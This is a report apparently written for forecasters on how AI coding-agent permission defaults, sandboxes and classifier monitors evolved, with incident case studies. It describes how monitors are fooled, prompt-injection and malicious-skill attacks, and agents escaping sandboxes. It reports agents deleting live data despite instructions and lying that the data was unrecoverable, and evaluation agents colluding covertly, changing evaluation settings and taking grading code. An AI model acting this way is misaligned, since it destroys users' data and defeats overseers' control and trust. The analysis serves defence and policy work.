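OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizeable minority let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One person had set a rule that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no checks.

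People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions carelessly. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The survey relied on self-reported behaviour and didn't count incidents. But the gap matters because reviewing a finished code change doesn't show which files the agent read or what it sent over the network along the way.

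Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Watching for trouble may be a better use of attention than answering every permission request, though it is harder when commands are more complicated or when someone runs several agents at once.

### Operating-system sandboxes

Codex can run most commands without asking because the operating system limits what they can do:

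1. The harness has the operating system start the command with reduced rights. Macs have a built-in feature for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, Codex uses a tool called bubblewrap together with seccomp, the feature behind Docker's system-call filter.
2. The command can read almost any file, but it can write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and it can't use the network.
3. Any program that the command starts has the same limits.
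4. If Codex needs to do more, it asks to run that command outside the sandbox.

A few folders inside the project stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds settings for the agent. Changes there could affect what runs after the command has finished.

Under these limits, a malicious command inside the sandbox can still read AWS keys from `.aws/credentials`, because reading is allowed nearly everywhere, but it can't send them to an attacker's server. If the user then approves a command with network access, that command can send the keys to the attacker. The protection therefore also depends on approval prompts, but only for the small share of commands that need an exception.

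A sandbox takes much more work to build than an approval prompt. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, so Windows users had to approve nearly every command or choose full access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why the features built into Windows didn't fit. One suits apps whose needs are known in advance, unlike an agent that runs arbitrary developer tools. Another creates a disposable Windows desktop that is separate from the user's own files and tools, and it isn't available on Windows Home.

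The team's first version limited file changes well. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave that identity permission to write in the project folder. Windows then allowed a write only if both the user's permissions and the sandbox's permitted it.

However, the prototype's limits on network access were weak. It set common tools to send their traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore that setting and open its own connection. The Windows firewall could block such connections, but it couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from other programs the same user had started. The final version therefore runs commands as a separate Windows user, whose network access the firewall blocks. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing a sandbox for all three systems (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex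 sandbox*).

Claude Code has a similar sandbox. Anthropic found that it reduced permission prompts by 84% but left it off by default. The likely reason, given in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that users have to configure the sandbox for each new thing they want the agent to do, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation.

Even when turned on, the sandbox leaves gaps. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it covers shell commands but not Claude's file-editing tools or any connected tool servers. By default, Claude can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox. A user's standing rule can approve that retry without a prompt, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

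OpenAI's internal rules for Codex are tighter than its customer defaults in that staff must keep the sandbox on, which rules out full access. They are looser in that Codex can contact a list of approved addresses without asking (OpenAI, 2026). A model reviews requests to go beyond these limits, and staff can't override the central requirements. An employer can impose a setup like this on all its staff, but individual customers would have to build it themselves.

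### A virtual machine for office workers

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Claude Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine with its own kernel and files. It could reach only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. The user's saved passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox can run a command unsandboxed, but this version of Cowork had no mechanism for such exceptions.

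Anthropic later relaxed the design. Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program that controls the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers outside, partly because some need to reach other programs on the machine. These servers now have the same access as any other software the user installs.

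The isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring what the agent does inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

### Classifier review

Claude Code's current default, called auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a decision by another model:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules first, but sets aside any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the popular rule for `python`.
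2. It lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. Certain sensitive files are exceptions, such as those that run whenever a terminal opens.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls.
4. A quick first check allows the action or flags it. If it flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding.
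5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns Claude about anything suspicious. But the classifier then lacks some context. If Claude cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

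By default, the classifier blocks Claude from mass-deleting data in cloud storage, releasing to a live service, or sending private data elsewhere. It also blocks commands that download a script and immediately run it. Anthropic's instructions for installing Claude Code give new users a command of this kind. But the classifier lets Claude install packages that the project already lists. If an attacker has taken over one of those packages, the user has to rely on npm's defences.

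Users can add limits by stating them in the conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a harder test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly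 authorise overwriting its history.

Codex has an optional version of this called Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026. It reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Without Auto-review, the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

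In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of selected prompt-injection attacks. When the researchers also counted attacks that deleted or altered data, the refusal rate for attacks fell to 90.2%, though they thought many of the additional attacks it missed weren't serious enough to block. Human and automated attackers also misled Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI warns users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee.

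### How classifier review became the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging users on those plans for the classifier's extra computation, so turning auto mode off would not save them money.

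Business customers initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, apart from the health-privacy exception. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended still start in manual mode, where the harness blocks any action that lacks a required approval.

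### The evidence for the change

The strongest evidence comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one planted dangerous command. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Nothing dangerous ran even if they approved the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) |
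| Classifier | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) |

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Asking these testers to approve every command as well would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, which suggests that an inattentive person adds very little even as a second check.

The exact numbers are still open to doubt, mainly because the testers were not risking their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk may be more careful, but someone working alone at the end of a long day may be less careful than a tester who knows a study is under way. The commands were also designed to be clearly dangerous, and the earlier classifier did somewhat worse on real cases, where the danger depended on what the user had intended.

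Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want a favourable result, since fewer interruptions let Claude work longer. In its announcement, Anthropic promotes this benefit and reports that auto mode users at business customers submit about 25% more code changes. Those users had chosen auto mode, so they may already have been more productive.

Evidence from real projects, which the experiment lacked, also favors auto mode, but the difference is smaller. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users had chosen their own modes, the sample covered only people who had agreed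 to let Anthropic use their data, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

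Trajectory Labs' July 2026 comparison is limited evidence for the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. No attack on Claude succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed. The comparison is more informative about Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two thirds. But Anthropic didn't report results for Codex's default, in which a person answers the permission requests, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon after the test.

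### How many more dangerous actions would cancel the gain

A better check doesn't reduce harm if the agent attempts many more dangerous actions. The number that get through is

attempts × share missed.

Testers approving commands let through 86.4 of every 100 dangerous attempts, while the classifier let through 11. The classifier would let through as many as the testers did if the agent made 86.4 ÷ 11 ≈ 7.9 times as many dangerous attempts in auto mode as it does when people approve commands. Beyond that, the classifier leaves the user worse off, assuming the average attempt does the same harm in both modes.

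That threshold depends heavily on how carefully the user would otherwise have checked. The careful reviewers in this table are hypothetical.

| What the classifier replaces | Missed before | Missed by the classifier | Break-even increase in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks at all | 100% | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | 11% | 8.6 times |
| The average tester | 86.4% | 11% | 7.9 times |
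| The average tester, with the classifier's early miss rate on real cases | 86.4% | 17% | 5.1 times |
| A reviewer who catches half | 50% | 11% | 4.5 times |
| A reviewer who catches 90% | 10% | 11% | 0.9 times |

For a very careful reviewer, auto mode is slightly worse even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Anthropic makes a similar point and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

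The 25% rise in submitted code changes doesn't rule out an eightfold increase in dangerous attempts, because code changes are a poor measure of those attempts. Auto mode encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, and people can leave it running for hours or start several agents. After a block, Claude also tries another route, which may itself be dangerous.

In real sessions, serious unrequested harm was 2.6 times as common with manual approval as in auto mode. Based on the experiment, the ratio would be 7.9 if dangerous attempts were equally common in both. Sessions in auto mode may have contained roughly three times as many dangerous attempts (7.9 ÷ 2.6), or real users may catch more than the testers did. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the way Anthropic selected the sessions could also account for the difference.

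Sessions without any checks limit the overall benefit further. Suppose that a quarter of sessions bypass checks and that the rest move from manual approval to auto mode. If every session has the same number of dangerous attempts, the share that gets through falls from about 90% to 33%:

- Before: 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 86.4% = 89.8%
- After: 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 11% ≈ 33%

In this example, three quarters of what still gets through comes from sessions without checks, so improving the classifier further would achieve much less than persuading people to stop bypassing it. Auto mode may help with that, since it removes the interruptions that led many people to bypass the checks. One of the most useful numbers Anthropic could publish is therefore how far the share of sessions without checks has fallen from a quarter since August.

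### Is dropping the prompts a loosening?

Hardening, as defined for the older tools, means that code or an agent can do less than before unless someone allows more. Auto mode does not meet that definition, because many commands that used to need a person's approval now run without it.

But the old prompts don't meet the stricter standard applied to Office macros either. Under that standard, a default was protective only if the warning itself offered no way to continue, and every approval prompt has a "yes" option. Auto mode is closer to npm 12 in this respect, because a blocked action stays blocked unless the user approves it from a separate list or specifically tells Claude to do it. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, are supposed to stay blocked whatever the user tells Claude, and the user has to leave auto mode to allow them.

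Much of the confusion disappears if the human check and the technical boundary are recorded separately.

| Change | Human check | Technical boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code adds an optional sandbox | Fewer prompts for those who use it | Tighter for those who use it |
| Codex gets a sandbox on Windows | Fewer prompts | Tighter |
| Codex adds optional Auto-review, April 2026 | A model replaces the user for those who choose it | Unchanged |
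| Claude Code makes auto mode the default, August 2026 | A model replaces the user for most actions | Unchanged |
| Codex retires its `untrusted` setting, August 2026 | Users lose a stricter option | Unchanged |

The `untrusted` setting made Codex ask before any command that changed something, even if the sandbox already limited that command. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) counts the setting's removal among several hardening changes, although it took away a human check and left the sandbox unchanged. Someone who records only whether an agent became "stricter" could classify this change either way.

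Like a human reviewer, a classifier judges each action and can make mistakes or be fooled by an attacker. A sandbox, by contrast, blocks a forbidden connection whatever the reason for it. Only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft in Anthropic's pasted-prompt exercise, and Claude Code's default still doesn't include them.

A forecasting question should therefore specify either the human check or the technical boundary. Two examples with clear answers are "Will a person have to approve network access?" and "Will Claude Code run shell commands in a sandbox by default?"

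## Attacks and accidents involving agents, and what changed after them

An agent can do serious harm by mistake, without any attacker. This section therefore uses the same six dates as for older tools, but replaces the first serious attack with the first serious incident, whether deliberate or accidental. The test of seriousness stays the same.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit is an online service where people build apps by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent falsely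 claimed that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin later restored it.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that this was a demonstration app, though the deleted data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. That interruption makes the incident serious even though the data came back.

The accident was possible because Replit by default used one database for previews, testing and the finished app. An agent meant only to experiment could therefore change live data, and the only safeguard was instructions in the conversation, which a model may not follow. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that such a deletion "should never be possible" and that the company had begun separating the databases automatically. According to SaaStr, the announcement came within 72 hours of the problem.

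Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation of development and live databases as standard for all new apps. Older apps whose development database still runs on Replit's previous infrastructure get a separate live database only if the user turns it on when publishing. Some copied apps shared a database with the original app until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the accident.

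Replit now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so protection against this indirect route depends on the user.

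Masad also announced an optional planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

### The tampered Amazon Q release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension in the VS Code editor. Someone who claimed responsibility for tampering with it told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to its public source code on 13 July 2025 and received administrator access. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that they added a prompt designed to make the agent wipe data, and that the official release of 17 July included it. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total doesn't show how many received the tampered version.

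AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an error in the malicious code prevented it from running. The tampering harmed nobody, so it doesn't count as a serious incident, but only the attacker's mistake kept it from becoming one.

The weakness was in how AWS released the extension. The build system held a GitHub token with more rights than it needed, and anything added to the source code went into the next release automatically. AWS replaced the token, removed the malicious code and published a clean version. The bulletin lists no change to what Amazon Q may do on a user's machine.

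Amazon Q's defaults did become stricter that month, but in response to security researchers' reports about prompt injection, according to a separate AWS bulletin (2025). On 17 July, the day of the tampered release, AWS shipped an update that made the agent ask for confirmation before running certain commands, and on 29 July it extended this to some network commands. Matching changes to incidents by date alone would wrongly attribute the stricter defaults to the tampering. The protection is also partial, because users can still approve the commands.

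### The Nx packages that called on coding agents

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours. An install script searched each machine for passwords and keys and posted what it found in a public GitHub repository. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* reports that the script also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini.

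The script started these agents in their full-access modes and asked them to search the user's files. Wiz's *s1ngularity* found that this worked in hundreds of cases, though the AI companies' safeguards sometimes blocked it. Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*.

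It is less clear how much the agents added. The install script already had the user's rights and could have searched the files itself, so the agents mainly saved the attackers from programming the search. The case is therefore stronger evidence about npm's old default of running install scripts than about the defaults of agents.

An older change to a default also failed to protect Nx. In February 2023, two and a half years before the attack, GitHub made read-only access the default for automated builds in new repositories, but it didn't update existing ones. Nx's repository still had the old setting, which let builds change the project, and the attackers used that access as a step toward getting the npm token.

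Nx moved to trusted publishing, began requiring a person to approve each release with two-factor login, and stopped running outside contributors' builds without approval. It also changed a default in Nx Console, its editor extension, which had been installing new versions of Nx automatically, including the malicious ones. According to Safety's timeline, the team discovered this at 3:33 on 27 August and released a version without automatic installation at 8:33.

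No agent maker is known to have changed a default because of the attack. A program running with the user's rights can still try to start that user's agent with its checks turned off. Removing full-access modes would prevent this but would also affect everyone who uses them deliberately.

### Trusting a folder and trusting an address

A project's settings can include commands that run automatically, so agents need to treat settings in a stranger's project as untrusted. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Anthropic disclosed that between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers had reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user consented. It fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's settings.

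The fixes apply to everyone and add no new option, so they count as hardenings. Their lags are unknown because Anthropic did not publish the dates of the fixes or any report of a victim. The fixes may have come before the public warning, as Docker's short list of capabilities did.

A related problem in Amazon Q meant that opening a malicious project could automatically run commands from its configuration files, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), published on 23 June. It affected versions of the underlying software before 1.65.0. The user had to trust the project first, but AWS still classed the behaviour as a flaw. That implies a narrower view of consent, in which agreeing to work in a folder doesn't mean agreeing to run whatever is in it.

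Anthropic also disclosed the flaw that let an attacker collect files through an address on Claude Cowork's approved list. Its fix is also on for everyone, with no setting to choose. The company concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there. A phrase such as "network access limited by default" could therefore mislead a forecaster, because two products with the same kind of limit may allow very different things.

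Willison (2026), a developer who often writes about AI tools, praised Anthropic's account because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly. This lack of documentation also skews the evidence, because a company that publishes its flaws will appear to have had and fixed more of them than one that repairs its product quietly.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. Its public directory, ClawHub, offers skills, which are bundles of written instructions and sometimes code. An installed skill can use the agent's access to files, accounts and the command line. Publishing a skill required little more than a GitHub account at least a week old.

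ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. Many posed as cryptocurrency trading or social media tools, with documentation that included instructions to download something else, much as ClickFix pages do. Unit 42 cites the security firm Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious.

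ClawHub's first response came quickly. On 9 February, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* that the directory had started sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. A language model also assessed what each skill would do. OpenClaw said it would block skills judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones but keep them available, and recheck every active skill daily. It acknowledged the main limitation, which is that a skill can misuse an agent through ordinary written instructions that resemble no known virus.

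Malicious skills continued to appear. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs, and one delivered similar malware in a form that the scanners missed. The other two contained no conventional malware. One made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't give a rate, but the two financial schemes show that checking agent add-ons only for malware is not enough.

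In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. ShadyPanda's browser extensions had worked the same way.

### What ClawHub now requires

By November 2026 ClawHub no longer released a skill while its scan was still running. OpenClaw's *Publishing* sets out these steps:

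1. The publisher submits a skill or plugin with a token that must have the right to publish under the chosen name.
2. ClawHub checks the version, the files and the information about the source.
3. It stores the release out of public view and runs automated security checks on those exact files.
4. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, the release never becomes public.

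ClawHub has additional rules for plugins. A plugin's name must begin with its owner's name, so a stranger can't publish under an organisation's name, and the publisher must identify the exact version of the source code. ClawHub also offers trusted publishing, but this is optional and can't be used for a plugin's first release.

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans hidden installation commands and undeclared requests for passwords or private keys. It also bans installers that pipe a download into a shell, unless people can clearly review them. The add-on directory is less than a year old, and it restricts an installation method that much older developer tools still use.

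Anyone can still publish on ClawHub, which OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes as "open to publishing", but accounts that show signs of abuse get automatic warnings and may be banned. The directory also keeps audit labels such as "Review" and "Warn", which suggests that users can still install some releases that raised doubts in the checks. These rules do not limit what a skill can do after installation. Review in Chrome's store leaves a similar gap.

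Tool servers, which connect agents to outside services, are harder to review if they run on somebody else's computer. A user can inspect a local server's code and stay on one version, but the operator of a remote server can change it at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory. It recommends treating all others as untrusted and trying them on fake data first, but this protects only people who read and follow the advice. The compromised server dforge-mcp ran locally and reached users through npm in September, so rules for agent directories would not have covered it.

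### A study of 290 reports

Well-known incidents are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software flaws. The reports cover 13 products. Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61) appear most often, which may mostly reflect how many people use them.

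Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing any damage. Across the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 44% involved unwanted changes to files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the damage went beyond the project folder. Where the report made clear whether the user could recover, the damage could not be fully undone in 40% of cases.

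Mistakes were reported much more often than attacks. The model did something the user didn't intend in 130 of the 290 reports, while prompt injection played a part in 21. The study probably undercounts attacks, because people usually notice and complain when their files vanish but may never find out that an attacker has copied their key.

Automatic approval contributed to 80 reports, or 28%. That share is close to the quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions that, according to Anthropic, start with permission checks bypassed, but the similarity doesn't show that bypassing them adds almost no risk. The 80 reports come from many products and include some without confirmed harm, and people who have turned off the checks may be less inclined to complain in public. The study shows that automatic approval often accompanies damage, but it doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

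Strict settings caused trouble as well. In 41 reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate tasks or left valuable files exposed. A default that blocks too much can lead users to turn off protection that would have prevented an accident. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The researchers built an alternative called YoloFS, which works at the level of the file system:

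1. The agent runs commands without asking, but its changes go into a separate holding area.
2. After each command, the agent sees which files the command actually changed and can undo the changes.
3. If a command tries to open something sensitive, such as a private key, the system stops it and asks the user.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and decides whether to keep them.

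YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads a secret, because a leak can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but they needed the user less often with it.

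YoloFS is a research system for Linux, and its designers ran these tests themselves. It still matters for forecasting, because earlier defaults tightened most easily when the stricter setting broke little. If agent makers can offer reliable undo on every operating system, they will have less reason to choose between constant permission prompts and unrestricted access.

### Which incidents moved defaults

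The table covers the three weaknesses with the clearest dates. The Replit column is based on Replit's own default, because no single product dominates this kind of service.

| Date to record | Replit: agent can change live data | ClawHub: unchecked add-ons | Coding agents: other programs can start them without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authoritative warning | 20 July 2025 at the latest | 4 February 2026 at the latest | Not established |
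| First serious incident | July 2025 | Late January 2026, if the malware found victims | 26 August 2025 at the latest (Nx) |
| First opt-in protection | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| First rival with a protective default | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Protective default | From July 2025 for new apps | November 2026 at the latest | Not reached |
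| Users can no longer easily switch it off | Not established | November 2026 at the latest | Not reached |

The incident lag is a few days for new Replit apps and at most about ten months for ClawHub. For agents that other programs can start without checks, it is more than 15 months so far. For npm, it was eight years from the first serious attack.

Replit and ClawHub could make changes quickly because each runs its own service, so users didn't have to install an update. It also helped that little existing software depended on the old behaviour. A new Replit app has no live data to move, and ClawHub was only weeks old when researchers found the malicious skills. Separation was more awkward for Replit's older apps and came much later.

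These lags are probably shorter than is typical for agents, because choosing famous incidents favours those to which a company felt obliged to respond. Lemkin had a large audience and Replit's chief executive answered in public, whereas most of the people in Zhong and colleagues' study only filed a complaint.

The changes were also narrow. Replit protected one kind of database, Anthropic closed specific gaps in its trust question and network list, and ClawHub began checking what came into its directory. After the Amazon Q tampering, AWS changed only its release process. People who used remote tool servers from outside a reviewed directory received only advice.

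The most far-reaching change to an agent's default in 2026 was Claude Code's move to classifier review. Anthropic based it on approval fatigue and its own experiment, not on any of these incidents. Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default ten months after the pasted-prompt exercise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison called it an "accidental cyberattack". OpenAI had chosen the agents' settings specifically for a cybersecurity evaluation, so the break-in is weak evidence about what Codex allows its customers' agents to do.

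In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* from November 2026, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

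A product's sandbox usually has to contain one agent working for one user. This evaluation involved hundreds of agents that could build on one another's discoveries, which made them harder to contain. That difference will shrink as companies sell larger teams of agents.

The legal consequences may affect product defaults sooner. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

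Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's summer report on the EU's AI Act. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, published by the same outlet in October, says some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

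In the decision rule for default-setters, this sort of pressure raises *s*, the share of the harm that a company bears itself. In the earlier invented example, a company that bore 5% of the harm kept its weak default. With the same costs, it would break even at 12.5%, since 0.125 × 40 + 1 = 6 (in millions of dollars). Any larger share would make switching worthwhile.

But both official actions concern harm that began in a company's own tests. If OpenAI loses in California, its most direct response would be to contain its evaluations better, which it could do without changing any settings in Codex. A ruling that made an agent's maker pay when a customer's agent deletes data or leaks keys would put much more pressure on makers to tighten product defaults. As of 5 December 2026, the reported investigations had not formally begun.

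## Where the comparison with agents holds and where it fails

At the historical rate among the eleven older defaults, a weak default has about a 15% chance of tightening within two years. Some differences between agents and those older tools should speed up a change, and others should slow it down. A forecaster can adjust the 15% for these differences instead of discarding it. The forecast here is for a stricter technical boundary, such as a sandbox that is on by default. Approval prompts need a separate forecast because Anthropic has already dropped most of them.

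### Adjusting a historical rate

One simple method works on the yearly rate:

1. Start with the rate for the whole reference class, which is 0.081 changes per year.
2. List how the new case differs from the average case in the class.
3. Give each difference a factor. A factor of 2 means that change comes at twice the usual rate, and 0.5 means half.
4. Multiply the rate by all the factors, then convert the result *r* into a probability over *t* years with 1 − e^(−*rt*).

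Doubling the rate raises the two-year chance from 15% to 28%, and halving it lowers the chance to 8%.

The factors are hard to estimate, including the one for breakage. The four older changes that broke little software took 6.9 years in total, or 4 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 0.58 changes per year, about seven times the average. But that figure comes from sorting the cases after learning how fast each changed. Kubernetes' system-call filter would also have broken little, yet it has stayed off for about five years since the proposal to enable it. Adding that case cuts the factor from about seven to about four. With so few cases, a careful forecaster should use a factor of no more than 2 or 3.

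Those four changes are also the only ones in the table that came within four years of a warning. Starting from the higher rate for recent warnings and then adding a factor for low breakage would therefore count them twice.

If a difference could either raise or lower the rate, the forecaster should average the resulting probabilities. For example, if it is equally likely to double or halve the rate, the two-year chance is (28% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 18%, close to the original estimate. But the forecast should move a lot once evidence shows which direction is right.

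### Seven differences

| Difference | Effect on the wait for a stricter boundary | Does the historical rate already reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few vendors set the defaults and update them automatically | Shorter, once a vendor has decided | Mostly |
| There is less old software to break | Shorter, for now | Partly |
| Prompt injection has no clean fix | Longer | Partly |
| Customers pay for broad access | Longer, especially for network limits | Partly |
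| Agents can do harm without an attacker | Somewhat shorter | No |
| A model can replace the human reviewer | Uncertain | No |
| Attackers also use AI | Uncertain | No |

Agent vendors can change a default quickly. Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, and began the switch a week later. Microsoft took almost six months to get from announcing its macro block to rolling it out, and npm 12 doesn't reach people who use an older copy bundled with Node.js. This difference deserves only a small factor, because vendors can loosen a default just as quickly, and because one organisation also controlled the default in all seven completed cases.

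Competition may even cancel it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 203 developers behind CodeReport Global's figures. Of the respondents, 91% used at least two agents, most often Claude Code (79%) and GitHub Copilot's agent mode (59%). The sample wasn't representative, but if many developers already have a second agent installed, a vendor that tightens its defaults alone risks losing work to a rival immediately.

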